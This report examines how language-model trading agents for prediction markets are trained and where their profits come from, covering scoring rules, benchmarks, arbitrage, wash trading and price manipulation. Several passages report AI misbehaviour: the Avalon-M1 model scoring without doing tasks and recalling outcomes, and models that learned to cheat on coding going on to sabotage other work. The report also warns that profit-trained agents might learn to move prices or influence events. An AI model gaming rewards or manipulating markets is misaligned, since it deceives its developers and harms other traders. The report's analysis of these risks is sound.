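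With a profit reward, the model ends its answer with an order. The two attempts could lead to the same order, as with Ann and Bob in the earlier example, and training would then not favor the accurate estimate. Order size would still affect the reward. Buying 400 contracts instead of 200 doubles the average reward if they are all available at $0.40. A profit reward therefore teaches the model which side to take and how much to buy, and improves its probabilities only when better ones would change the order.

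The developer can't calculate a Brier reward until the outcome is known, unless the agent trains on past questions. A profit reward can come earlier, when the agent sells, or after every price change if the developer counts gains on open positions. The reward then depends on how the developer values those positions. In the example order book, buying the 200 contracts at $0.40 leaves a best bid of $0.38 and a best ask of $0.42. The position has lost $4 if the developer values it at the bid, but nothing at the midpoint, which the agent's own order raised from $0.39 to $0.40. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), a paper on automated hedging, charges its agent the cost of closing its position at the end and warns that results with and without this charge are not comparable.

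### Training on accuracy

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 past Polymarket questions, and later added 100,000 program-generated ones. The reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. The model was given news headlines from before each forecast date and trained on each question only once, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes.

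On 1,265 later questions, the best version scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. The researchers then simulated buying one contract per question on the side the model favored, at one cent above the last quoted price. The trained model made $52 on $433 of purchases, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the trained model's profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%.

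The model made this profit although its forecasts were much less accurate than the market's, which is possible for the reasons Gu and colleagues give. But all four models made money, including the untrained one, even when the simulation forced them to bet on every question. They may all have had information that the prices lacked, or some quoted prices may have been so out of date that no real seller would have accepted them.

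A proper scoring rule can also stop working properly inside a training algorithm. A standard method called GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two answers, the better one then always gets +1 and the other −1, however small the difference between them. The higher probability wins whenever the event happens, so its expected advantage is

t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1

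where t is the true probability. If t is above 50%, training favors the higher answer all the way up to 100%. Turtel and colleagues did see this overconfidence. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, also report that training of this kind harms calibration in practice.

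Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, used a simpler reward and got a different result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read bitcoin's daily price, volume and technical indicators and label the next day as bullish, bearish or in between. The reward was 1 if the label and its format were correct, and 0 otherwise. The trained model labeled days more accurately than the untrained one but earned a lower return in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report a return of −14.8% for the most accurate agent.

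The reward counted every correct label equally, whatever the size of the price change. An agent that gains 1% on each of three days and loses 5% on the fourth is right 75% of the time but down about 2%. The same reward would favor answering YES on an event contract that costs $0.97 and has a 95% chance of paying $1, even though buying it loses 2 cents on average.

Jang and colleagues describe their result as both an objective mismatch and reward hacking. "Objective mismatch" fits better, since the model did what it was rewarded for. Their experiment tested labels for bitcoin's next move, not probabilities for event contracts, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that better forecasting can reduce profit. In Turtel and colleagues' simulation, training on the Brier score increased profit.

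Other projects have trained forecasters without rewarding trades. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes a model trained on about 10,000 questions and rewarded for assigning more probability to what happened. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the Polymarket price as the target, treating it as the best available estimate of the true probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that prices provide more frequent feedback than outcomes but include the market's errors. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, and rewards the model based on another model's grade of its work.

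### Training on wealth

No published experiment seems to train a language model on profit from real trades on Kalshi or Polymarket. *Alpha-R1* (2025) rewards a language model for returns above a benchmark, but in stocks. The closest case is *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained in 147 environments. Up to nine copies of the model work as a team and share one reward. At least six of the environments involve simulated betting. Five of those six cover sports, and the sixth has the same name as Cheng and colleagues' PolyBench. If that environment replays Polymarket prices, Avalon-M1 is probably the first language model trained on simulated prediction-market profit.

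Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, describe the football environment. The agent works through a past English Premier League season, builds statistical models from historical data and bets at bookmakers' closing odds. After each matchday, its reward is

log(W after / W before)

where W is its money. Over the season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth over starting wealth, which is the quantity the Kelly criterion maximizes. Three seasons are for training and a later one is for testing. Every model that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average. The best lost 8%, against a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%.

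A logarithmic reward causes trouble when an agent loses everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Zarov and colleagues therefore calculate each run's advantage as

A = (1/β) × (X^β / average X^β − 1)

where X is the run's final wealth divided by its starting wealth, and the average covers all runs of the same task. Setting β to 1 compares runs by plain profit, while a β close to zero compares them by log wealth. They used 0.2582, which keeps every advantage above −3.9. The table applies the formula to four imaginary runs that each start with £100.

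| Final wealth | Advantage with plain profit | With β = 0.2582 | With log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | +1.66 | +2.06 | +2.19 |
| £100 | −0.33 | +0.27 | +0.80 |
| £100 | −0.33 | +0.27 | +0.80 |
| £1 | −0.99 | −2.61 | −3.80 |

With plain profit, the £400 run raises the average so much that training discourages the two runs that kept their money. With log wealth, training encourages those runs and discourages near-ruin almost four times as strongly. Agents described as "trained on profit" can therefore have quite different attitudes to risk.

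An agent can also avoid losses by not betting. In one run on mixed martial arts, the copy of the model assigned to review the team's strategy tested it on past fights and found that it lost 4.4%. The copy in charge then stopped the betting. That was sensible, but a model that always stops never learns to bet well. KellyBench therefore requires at least one bet per matchday, though a penny is enough. In several environments, Zarov and colleagues exclude runs with zero reward from training.

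### How many trades it takes to see an edge

A contract priced near $0.50 pays $1 or nothing, so the profit on it has a standard deviation of about 50 cents. The average profit over n independent trades has a standard error of 50/√n cents. An edge of 3 cents reaches two standard errors when

n = (2 × 50 / 3)² ≈ 1,100

Stock returns are noisy too. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that a single run covering a year of trading was not enough to distinguish most models from one another.

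*JockeyBench* (2026), a test on horse racing, shows how misleading profit can be over a few runs. One of six runs with the same model made ¥1,470, while the other five lost an average of ¥47,568. Three winning tickets provided 55% of the profitable run's payouts. Four of the five losing runs had more accurate forecasts than the profitable one, as measured by Brier score. If these six runs had been a training group with profit as the reward, training would have reinforced the lucky run over those four.

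Noise slows learning but doesn't prevent it, because a training program can average over far more trades than an owner would watch. The number of trades needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A behavior that adds 10 cents per contract, instead of 3, reaches two standard errors after 100 trades. Raising an event's probability by ten percentage points would add that much, so profit training could reinforce such influence sooner than a small forecasting edge, if the agent tried it and it worked. This follows from the arithmetic, but no experiment has tested it on prediction markets.

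### Selection among 500 agents

Agha (2026), a senior thesis at Claremont McKenna College, describes a system that used evolutionary selection to decide which Polymarket trading agents to keep and which to replace. It ran about 500 agents at a time, using a 72-billion-parameter language model and a statistical filter. Each agent estimated a probability and traded on the difference between its estimate and the market price. Over 34 days, 3,157 different agents made 113,346 resolved paper trades.

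Agha regressed profit per trade on the size of the disagreement, controlling for the agent, the day and features of the trade. An increase of 10 percentage points in disagreement was associated with about $24.50 more profit per trade, and the estimate was 24.5 standard errors from zero. Agha also randomly reassigned the disagreements within each agent's history 1,000 times, and none of these reassignments produced as strong a relationship.

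The number of trades exaggerates the strength of this evidence. If hundreds of agents built on the same language model make the same bet, they win or lose together, and shuffling each agent's history separately does not account for this. Paper trading could also produce the relationship by itself. When a recorded price is out of date, an agent with fresh news will disagree strongly with it and appear to profit, although nobody would still sell at that price. Raven-Agent's live decisions showed the opposite pattern, since staking more on larger disagreements made its losses much worse.

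Agha also found that 81% of the agents in the top tenth over the first half of their trades were still there in the second half. But about 500 agents were active at a time, and 3,157 were active over the 34 days, so the average agent lasted only five or six days. The two halves of an agent's trades may therefore cover the same news and the same few events.

The average agent had about 36 resolved trades. If profit per contract has a standard deviation of 50 cents, an agent with a 3-cent edge would beat one with no edge only about 60% of the time over 36 independent trades. Selecting agents on such short records would mostly keep the lucky ones, unless their edges differed by much more than 3 cents.

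Agha also ran the system with real money in 65 wallets for 19 days. The 1,791 trades realized a loss of 7.2% of the deposits, but gains on open positions roughly offset it. Agha traces the loss to a software fault that placed aggressive bets when the model had no estimate, and reports a profit and an 82.5% win rate after fixing it. The fault is a plausible explanation, but the win rate is hard to interpret without the prices paid.

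### Replay and live trading

A developer can train a trading agent on recorded prices or on a live exchange, and this choice limits what the agent can learn. In the simplest kind of replay, the agent's orders have no effect on later prices. *Distributional Deep Hedging* writes this assumption as

next market state ~ P(· | current market state)

with the agent's order missing from the right-hand side. The event in a replay has also already happened. Moving the price or influencing the event therefore cannot increase the reward.

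A replay can still reward trades that would be impossible on an exchange. In the example order book, an agent that buys the 200 contracts at $0.40 would have to pay $0.42 for more. If the next recorded snapshot shows the same 200 contracts at $0.40, a simulation that ignores the agent's earlier purchase lets it buy them again. Arora and Malpani's replay of Kalshi's order books includes fees and limited quantities, which makes such mistakes less likely, but the recorded traders still cannot react to the agent.

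Paper trading at live prices has the same weakness. A hobbyist's page on AlphaNeural describes a reinforcement-learning agent, apparently not a language model, for Polymarket's 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts. The hobbyist claims a profit of $50,195 from 29,176 paper trades in about ten hours, an average of $1.72 per $500 position. If the contracts cost about $0.50 each, that is 0.17 cents per contract, so prices 0.2 cents worse would have wiped out the profit.

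Replays can also reward a model for remembering results. In a cricket environment, Avalon-M1 won 61.8% of its bets, while the market's odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having read the results before training began. They made 305 fixes across 114 environments during the project, many after the model had found a way to score without doing the task.

On a live exchange, every purchase needs a real seller and nobody knows the result in advance. But the reward includes any money the agent makes by moving the price, influencing the event or affecting the ruling on how the market resolves.

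| Way to raise the reward | Replay with fixed prices | Live trading |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast better than the market | Yes | Yes |
| Remember the outcome | Yes | No |
| Buy at prices no one would offer | Yes | No |
| Move the price and sell | No | Yes |
| Influence the event or its resolution source | No | Yes, if the agent has the means |

The table is based on how the two environments work. No published experiment seems to have trained the same language model in both and compared the results. Some researchers use a middle option, a simulated market in which prices respond to the agent's orders. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which studies collusion, uses one.

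Large-scale training on live prediction markets could be feasible with tiny trades, although Wang and colleagues argue that it is infeasible because every trial spends real money. Suppose a developer used 10,000 questions with four attempts each, as in one of Turtel and colleagues' training runs, and bought one Kalshi contract per attempt. At a price of $0.50 with a 3-cent spread, fees and spreads would cost about 3.5 cents per contract, or $1,400 in total. Waiting for the outcomes is slower than a replay, but *FutureWorld* (2026) already trains forecasters on open questions and delivers the reward after they resolve. But single-contract orders would hardly move prices, and an agent would earn almost nothing from influencing an event. To learn that such influence is profitable, the agent would have to trade larger amounts, which would also make its mistakes more expensive.

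An agent trained on a replay may later trade live, where it has a real stake in the outcome. Its training would never have rewarded market manipulation, but a language model has read about it in ordinary text. Habits learned in training can also spread to other tasks. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage other work. It is not known whether learning to exploit unrealistic fills would affect a trading agent in a similar way.

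## Ways to profit without forecasting

Suppose Kalshi and Polymarket both list a contract on whether next month's inflation figure will exceed 3%. YES costs $0.46 on Kalshi, and NO costs $0.51 on Polymarket. A trader who buys one of each pays $0.97 and receives $1 whatever the figure is. This is arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices without betting on the event. The 3-cent profit comes from whichever seller asked too little.

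The example needs two exchanges because a bid for YES at $0.49 on Polymarket is also an offer of NO at $0.51. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, replayed a week of Polymarket's order-book messages, more than 308 million in all, and found that the YES and NO sides mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated glitches.

### Fees and orders that fail to fill

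Fees take most of the 3-cent profit on each pair. The table shows the profit after fees on 200 pairs, which cost $194 and pay $200, at Kalshi's standard taker rate and the rates Polymarket introduced in November 2026.

| Subject of the contract | Kalshi fee | Polymarket fee | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | $3.48 | $0 | $2.52 |
| Economics or weather | $3.48 | $0.50 | $2.02 |
| Sport, finance or elections | $3.48 | $2.50 | $0.02 |

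The inflation trade earns about 1%. The trader has to wait until the contracts settle to collect it, because neither exchange will offset its own contract against one held on the other.

Nobody can buy on two exchanges at exactly the same moment. Suppose the Kalshi order fills, but someone else takes the Polymarket offer first. The trader now holds 200 YES contracts that cost $95.48 with the fee. Selling them immediately at a bid of $0.44 brings in $84.55 after another fee, so the trader loses $10.93, more than the profit from five successful trades. The trader could instead wait for another cheap NO offer, but until one appears, the position is an ordinary bet on inflation that could lose the whole $95.48.

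### When two exchanges settle the same event differently

In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) matched contracts across ten exchanges, using more than 100,000 events from 2018 to 2025. About 6% of the events were listed on more than one exchange at the same time. Prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2% to 4% on average, even after allowing for trading costs. They attribute these gaps to the need to hold both contracts until settlement, rather than to disagreement about the events.

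Contracts that look equivalent may follow different rules. Kalshi settles its contract on New York's high temperature from a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport. A trader who buys YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket, both on whether the high will pass 80°F, loses both bets if the temperature passes 80°F at LaGuardia but not in Central Park.

| Central Park | LaGuardia | Kalshi YES pays | Polymarket NO pays | Total |
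|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80°F | Above 80°F | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| 80°F or below | 80°F or below | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Above 80°F | 80°F or below | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| 80°F or below | Above 80°F | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the park reaches 79°F and the airport 82°F, the trader loses the whole stake on a trade that was supposed to be riskless. The pair is worth $1 on average only if the two stations are equally likely to disagree in either direction. If the airport tends to be warmer, YES should be cheaper on Kalshi, so an apparent discount of 3 cents may only reflect that difference in temperature.

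### Baskets of outcomes and linked contracts

When the YES prices in a contest with several candidates add up to less than $1, a trader can buy YES on all of them. If three candidates cost $0.50, $0.30 and $0.17, the set costs $0.97 and pays $1, provided that nobody else can win. If the YES prices add up to more than $1, the trader can buy NO on every candidate instead. Two of the three NO contracts will pay $1 each, so a set that costs $1.95 returns $2.

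Polymarket has a program called the NegRisk Adapter that lets traders collect part of this money early. NO on candidate A plus NO on candidate B pays $1 if either of them wins and $2 if candidate C wins, which is the same as $1 in cash plus a YES contract on C. The Adapter makes that exchange immediately. It can't make the reverse exchange, so a trader who has bought a cheap set of YES contracts usually has to hold it until settlement.

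Gebele and colleagues used this difference to study how well arbitrage keeps prices consistent. In sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes of profitable mispricing in the direction the Adapter doesn't support and 36 in the direction it does. This is good evidence that arbitrage makes prices more consistent, as its defenders usually argue, though a mispricing can also disappear because a maker changes an offer. Consistent prices can still be wrong, since prices of $0.50, $0.30 and $0.20 add up to $1 even if the third candidate is the likely winner.

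Arbitrage can also exploit people who price logically linked contracts separately. For example, a team that wins by at least two goals also wins the match. If YES on the team winning the match costs $0.50 and NO on the two-goal win costs $0.45, a trader can buy both for $0.95. The pair pays $2 if the team wins by one goal and $1 otherwise.

Finding these links requires reading, so a language model seems well suited to it, but it can report many false ones. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) used a DeepSeek model to check 46,360 pairs of Polymarket markets on the 2024 US elections. The model classified 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automated check reduced these to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them. Some of the rejected pairs were only loosely related, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. In others, the model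 had confused the popular vote with the electoral college. An agent that trades on a false link has made two ordinary bets and can lose both.

### The $40 million estimate

Saguillo and colleagues also estimated how much traders had earned from arbitrage on Polymarket. For markets that resolved between 1 April 2024 and 1 April 2025, they examined each account's purchases and sales in windows of about an hour. If an account had bought contracts covering every outcome, they counted the guaranteed payout minus the cost as profit. They deducted no fees because Polymarket charged none on trades at the time. The total was $39.59 million, of which the top account earned $2.01 million.

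| Kind of arbitrage | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying YES and NO on the same contract for less than $1 | $5.90 million |
| Selling YES and NO on the same contract for more than $1 | $4.68 million |
| Buying NO on several outcomes of one contest | $17.31 million |
| Buying YES on several outcomes of one contest | $11.09 million |
| Selling contracts on several outcomes of one contest | $0.62 million |
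| Trading linked markets | $0.10 million |

The one-hour window makes the estimate too high. A trader might buy YES at $0.46 and then, after the price has risen for 40 minutes, buy NO at $0.51. The 3-cent profit came from taking a risk on the price, but the method counts it as arbitrage. Since Polymarket's YES and NO offers mirror each other, most of the $10.6 million in the top two rows probably came from price movements like this. One account made $58,983 in a single trade by buying both YES and NO for less than $0.02 each. On a mirrored order book, that is possible only if the price swung from one extreme to the other between the two purchases.

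Gebele and colleagues applied much stricter criteria to the same year and found only $291,424 in arbitrage profit. They counted a trade only if the account used the Adapter within about ten seconds of acquiring the contracts, or assembled a complete basket within ten minutes. They excluded trades that paired YES and NO on the same contract. This method misses slower arbitrage, so the true figure is probably between theirs and the $40 million estimate, which is about 136 times larger. The $40 million is best read as an upper estimate that includes many successful bets on price movements.

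Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million of profit over their whole study, which runs into 2026. Almost all of it involved the Adapter, but only $205,531 came from exchanging complete sets for cash. Most of the rest depended on the price the trader could get for the leftover YES contracts, and the researchers estimated some of those prices.

An agent looking for arbitrage now would make little per trade. The median profit on an Adapter exchange fell from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to $0.08 by early 2026, which suggests growing competition. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) finds that thin order books are the main limit on riskless profit in basketball contracts. Mispricings can also close before a slow agent sees them. Among the YES-side mispricings that Gebele and colleagues could time exactly, the median lasted 16 seconds, while cycles in *Prediction Arena*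 were 15 to 45 minutes apart. But 366 of the 624 mispricings whose duration they examined lasted more than 50 minutes, long enough for a slow agent to trade on. Faster traders may have left these alone because they didn't want to tie up money until settlement for such a small return.

### Market making

A market maker posts a bid and an ask and hopes other traders will take both. In the temperature contract's order book, a maker who buys at $0.38 and sells at $0.40 earns 2 cents from takers who want to trade immediately. Where Kalshi charges makers, fees reduce this to about 1.2 cents. Competition between makers also benefits takers by narrowing the gap between the bid and the ask.

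A maker can lose money to a taker who knows something the maker doesn't. If a new weather forecast makes the contract worth $0.55, someone will buy all 200 contracts at $0.40 before the maker cancels the offer. The maker then loses 15 cents per contract, which is more than seven round trips would have earned before fees. Makers therefore need to react quickly, but they don't need to forecast the weather better than everyone else. An agent that checks its offers every 15 minutes gives better-informed traders a lot of time to take them.

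In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) measured the gap between the midpoint and the worse prices that takers got on Polymarket. The median gap was 0.75 cents in 142 sports markets and about a hundredth of a cent in 35 geopolitical ones. A maker's usual margin is therefore very small, although results in individual sports markets varied enormously. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) describes a small group of makers who supply most of the liquidity and trade largely against amateurs.

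Rewards can make market making profitable even when the trades lose money. A maker who loses 0.2 cents per contract on trades but receives a rebate of 0.3 cents per contract from the exchange still earns 0.1 cents per contract.

Developers already steer language models towards market making. For their Kalshi replay, Arora and Malpani prompted GPT-4.1 nano to prefer standing offers and to consider placing them inside the spread. The small model still lost money with these instructions.

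### Reacting first to news and cryptocurrency prices

When a team scores or bitcoin jumps, some makers' old offers remain in the order book for a moment. A fast trader who pays $0.50 for a contract now worth $0.52 takes 2 cents from a slower maker. This differs from insider trading because the information is public, and the trader only needs to receive it and act on it sooner. A trader who arrives second finds the offer gone or pays a worse price. A program that buys within a second of a headline also has no time to check whether the headline is true.

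The taker fees that Polymarket introduced in January 2026 made the smallest of these trades unprofitable. Under the exchange's formula, a fee rate of 0.05 would cost 1.25 cents at a price of $0.50. A bot that used to earn 1 cent by correcting an out-of-date offer would now lose 0.25 cents, while one that found a 2-cent error would still earn 0.75 cents. At $0.95 the fee falls to 0.24 cents, so small corrections can still be profitable once a 15-minute bitcoin contract is almost decided.

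Fast traders can avoid the fee by posting offers, but then they too may be too slow to cancel them. The fee protects makers, who can offer better prices if fast traders pick off fewer of their orders. It also makes prices less accurate, because nobody has a reason to correct an error smaller than the fee.

### Near-certain contracts and long shots

A trader who puts $1,000 into NO contracts at about $0.96 receives about $1,042 if the event doesn't happen. This looks like easy money when the event is very unlikely. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give an example in which this 4.2% return takes most of a year to arrive, so much of it is simply payment for locking up the money. They describe the market price as

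price = D × probability

where D is at most 1 and falls when traders demand more for waiting or for the risk that something goes wrong with the exchange.

For example, suppose an event has a 99% chance of not happening, settlement is a year away, and traders want a return of 4% a year. A NO share then costs 0.99/1.04, or about $0.952. An agent that reads this price as a 95.2% forecast would calculate an edge of almost four percentage points, but would earn only the ordinary 4% return on its money. According to Gebele and Matthes, this effect explains a substantial share of the apparent errors in long-term prices.

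The person on the other side of the trade pays for this return. YES and NO together cost about $1, so when NO costs $0.952, YES costs about $0.048, although it is worth only $0.01. Long shots are therefore overpriced even if everyone agrees on the probability. People may also overestimate unlikely events. *Polymarket-v1 Database* reports that contracts priced at $0.30 or less lost money on average, while those at $0.40 or more gained. It compares this pattern to the long-standing bias towards long shots in horse-race betting.

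A trader can exploit the overpricing of long shots by buying NO on all of them without reading about any. Saguillo and colleagues note that Polymarket has publicized accounts that made a lot of money just by buying NO. The strategy wins often but in small amounts, and a single surprise, such as a candidate's withdrawal or an unexpected ruling on how a contract settles, can make many positions lose together.

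This is forecasting only in a very limited sense. The trader knows that one group of prices is usually too high, but a single line of code could trade on that. If an agent researches each contract, the research deserves credit only if the agent earns more than that line of code would.

### Copying successful accounts

Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone can copy an account that has made money. If the account has a real edge, the copier gets a smaller one. Suppose the true probability is 45%, and the successful trader buys every contract on offer at $0.40. The copier then has to pay $0.42, for an expected profit of 3 cents per contract instead of 5, before fees. The copier also has to notice when the other trader sells. A trader who knows about the copiers can profit by selling to them at the higher price.

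The visible account may also show only half of a trade. In the inflation example, the arbitrageur paid $102 for 200 NO contracts on Polymarket. If NO wins, that account shows a gain of $98, or 96%, and outsiders can't see the $92 loss on Kalshi. Someone who copied the Polymarket purchase would have made a roughly even bet on inflation while thinking they were following an expert. An account's profits may also be due to luck.

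### Trading with oneself

Wash trading means trading with oneself, or between accounts that one person controls, so that money moves without changing ownership. The trades make no profit by themselves, but the trader can profit if the exchange rewards trading volume or if the false activity attracts other traders. The exchange may withhold the reward if it detects wash trading, and taker fees add to the cost. At a fee rate of 0.05 and a price of $0.50, the fee on each trade is 2.5% of the money involved.

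Dubach looked for trades in which the same account was both buyer and seller, or bought and sold back immediately. Across 600 Polymarket markets and 6.4 million trades, such trades made up 0.97% of activity in the median market and 22.2% in the worst. These figures are lower bounds on wash trading, because the method misses groups of accounts that trade in a circle. Studies that map whole networks of accounts have found that wash trading makes up 25% to 70% of activity on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges. Dubach warns against applying that range to Polymarket, since those exchanges offer different rewards for fake volume.

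Trades between related accounts can also create a false record of profit. Gebele and colleagues found that three accounts appeared to make $381,748 within seven minutes on 12 December 2025, using 75 Adapter exchanges. That would have put them near the top of a ranking of accounts by profit that week. Market prices were close to $0.50 just before and after. The researchers suspected coordinated transfers rather than ordinary arbitrage and left these trades out of their total.

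### Who makes the money

A few accounts make most of the money on prediction markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, analysed nearly 82,000 accounts that bet on the November 2026 US midterm elections on Polymarket's overseas exchange. The top 1% took 91% of the profits, and more than half of the accounts lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors* adds that 82 accounts collected more than half of the winnings.

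The dollar figures are not quite consistent. Winnings totaled about $23 million, which puts the top 1%'s share at about $21 million, while the other 99% lost $15 million in total. Traders mostly win money from each other, so the top 1%'s gains should roughly equal the others' losses. Neither CBS News nor The Straits Times explains the $6 million gap, so the concentration of profits is more reliable than the totals.

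Another analysis found similarly concentrated profits but much smaller typical losses. Boston 25 News' *Do stocks beat prediction markets?* reports a Motley Fool study of about 313,000 Polymarket accounts in 210 busy markets that resolved in 2025. More than 82% lost money, but the median loss was 16 cents, and about 95% of accounts finished within $100 of breaking even. The top 1% of profitable accounts made about 85% of the profits. That group is smaller than the top 1% of all accounts, so the figure is not directly comparable with the midterm result. Accounts that bet more did somewhat better, but 73% of those that spent at least $1,000 still lost money.

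On Kalshi, New York City residents lost $17.6 million between 1 January and 11 August 2026, according to figures the city council released. Accounts labelled "institutional" won $210 million across the whole exchange over the same period. Kalshi told CBS News that the label includes individuals who trade through a company, and that better forecasters can earn more. That may be true, but the figures don't separate profits made by forecasting from those made by market making or arbitrage.

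There is no sound estimate of the share of profits that goes to bots. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective grouped automated and professional accounts together, identifying them by round-the-clock activity, high volume and trading in many markets. The published figures give no separate total for bots.

### Separating the sources of a bot's profit

A bot's profit is evidence of forecasting skill only after its owner has subtracted what it earned in other ways. Suppose a bot made $1,000 in a month. Its full trading record, including any accounts on other exchanges, might divide the profit like this:

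| Source | Profit |
|---|---|
| Pairs and baskets that paid whatever happened | $380 |
| Gaps between the bot's own bids and asks | $290 |
| Rebates | $150 |
| What a rule of always betting against long shots would have earned | $120 |
| Remaining bets on events | $60 |

Only the last $60 could reflect knowledge about particular events, and it could easily be luck. If it came from 400 independent bets of 25 contracts each, at prices near $0.50, chance would typically move the total by about $250 in either direction. The profit decomposition theorem shows that even a reliable profit on those bets wouldn't prove that the bot's probabilities were more accurate than the market's.

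A real trading record should list profits from selling early separately, because they may come from predicting other traders. For instance, Arora and Malpani tested a simple price rule that made money but used no information about what a contract was about.

The agents in *Prediction Arena* could not make markets or react first to news, so their losses are easier to interpret than the profits of a bot that posts offers and trades on several exchanges at once.

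## Whether a trader can move the price and gain from it

A trader who buys enough of a contract raises its price. If other traders then pay the higher price, the first trader can sell at a profit without knowing anything about the event. Trading or placing orders to create a misleading price is price manipulation, and whether it makes money depends mostly on how other traders react.

### Buying 1,000 contracts and selling them back

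Suppose a contract's order book holds bids for 400 contracts at $0.40 and 600 at $0.38. The table shows the asks and what happens when a trader buys 1,000 contracts at once.

| Ask price | Contracts on offer | Contracts bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.42 | 300 | 300 | $126 |
| $0.45 | 500 | 500 | $225 |
| $0.50 | 1,000 | 200 | $100 |

The order costs $451 and raises the best ask from $0.42 to $0.50. The midpoint rises from $0.41 to $0.45, although nothing has made the event more likely.

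The trader can't profit from this rise by selling, because the purchase used up asks but didn't raise the bids. Selling the 1,000 contracts immediately brings in $388, a loss of $63. Kalshi's standard fees on the two orders add about $34, for a total loss of $97. If the true probability is 41%, holding the contracts to settlement loses less on average, about $58 including the fee.

Keeping the price up would cost more, because anyone who thinks the contract is worth $0.41 can offer it at $0.49, and the manipulator has to buy those contracts too or let the best ask fall.

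### When a push pays

To break even after fees, the trader needs to sell the 1,000 contracts for about 48.6 cents each, but selling at the current bids would bring in an average of only 38.8 cents. Other traders would have to decide that the trader knows something and raise their bids by about ten cents.

A trader with good information can also gain by misleading other traders before acting on it. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) proves that honesty is the best strategy in Hanson's kind of market only under restrictive conditions. One condition is that each trader takes part only once, but a trading agent can return every few minutes.

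Suppose the price in Hanson's market is $0.50, b is $100, and a trader knows that the event has a 70% chance. If the trader buys until the price reaches $0.70, the expected profit is $8.23. The trader could instead first push the price down to $0.40. The table shows the total expected profit if the trader then buys up to $0.70 after other traders have reacted.

| Reaction to the false start | Price before the trader buys | Total expected profit |
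|---|---|---|
| Others push the price further down | $0.30 | $23.74 |
| Nobody trades | $0.40 | $8.23 |
| Others correct the price | $0.50 | −$1.92 |

The false start beats honest trading only if other people push the price further in the wrong direction.

Pushing the price can also be profitable if the trader has a larger stake elsewhere. Suppose the trader in the order-book example also holds 5,000 contracts on the same event at another exchange, where people watch this price. The $97 loss is worth taking if the trader can then sell those contracts for more than two cents extra each.

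A trader's interest in the price doesn't have to be financial. For example, a campaign may want its candidate to look like the favorite. Asterisk notes that news organizations increasingly cite Polymarket, and gives the example of the Financial Times reporting its odds on US inflation in March 2026. A misleading price can therefore reach people who never trade.

### Why other traders may correct the price

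In the example, the sellers receive $451 for contracts worth $410, so they expect to gain the $41 that the manipulator expects to lose. The main argument that prediction markets resist manipulation is that a manipulator pays other people to find out what the contract is really worth.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, go further and argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They adapt a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which dealers see only the total of all orders. One trader knows the contract's value, and the remaining orders have nothing to do with it. In Kyle's original version, the informed trader's expected profit is

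σ(value) × σ(other orders) / 2

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies. If the uninformed orders vary twice as much, the informed trader can trade twice as much without giving the information away, and earns twice the profit. The price ends up just as accurate as before.

Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target that other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on prices, because the others expect it and allow for it. But the more uncertain they are about the target, the more an informed trader can earn, so more people become informed. This can make the price more accurate on average.

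The argument holds only if someone can find out the truth for less than the manipulator is losing. In the order-book example, that loss is $41 before fees. This won't pay for much of a professional analyst's time, but it would pay for plenty of research by a language model.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some participants an incentive to distort the price. The other participants changed which offers they would accept, and the price stayed about as accurate as it was without manipulators. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) presented evidence that manipulators can make prices less accurate, though their design favored the manipulators.

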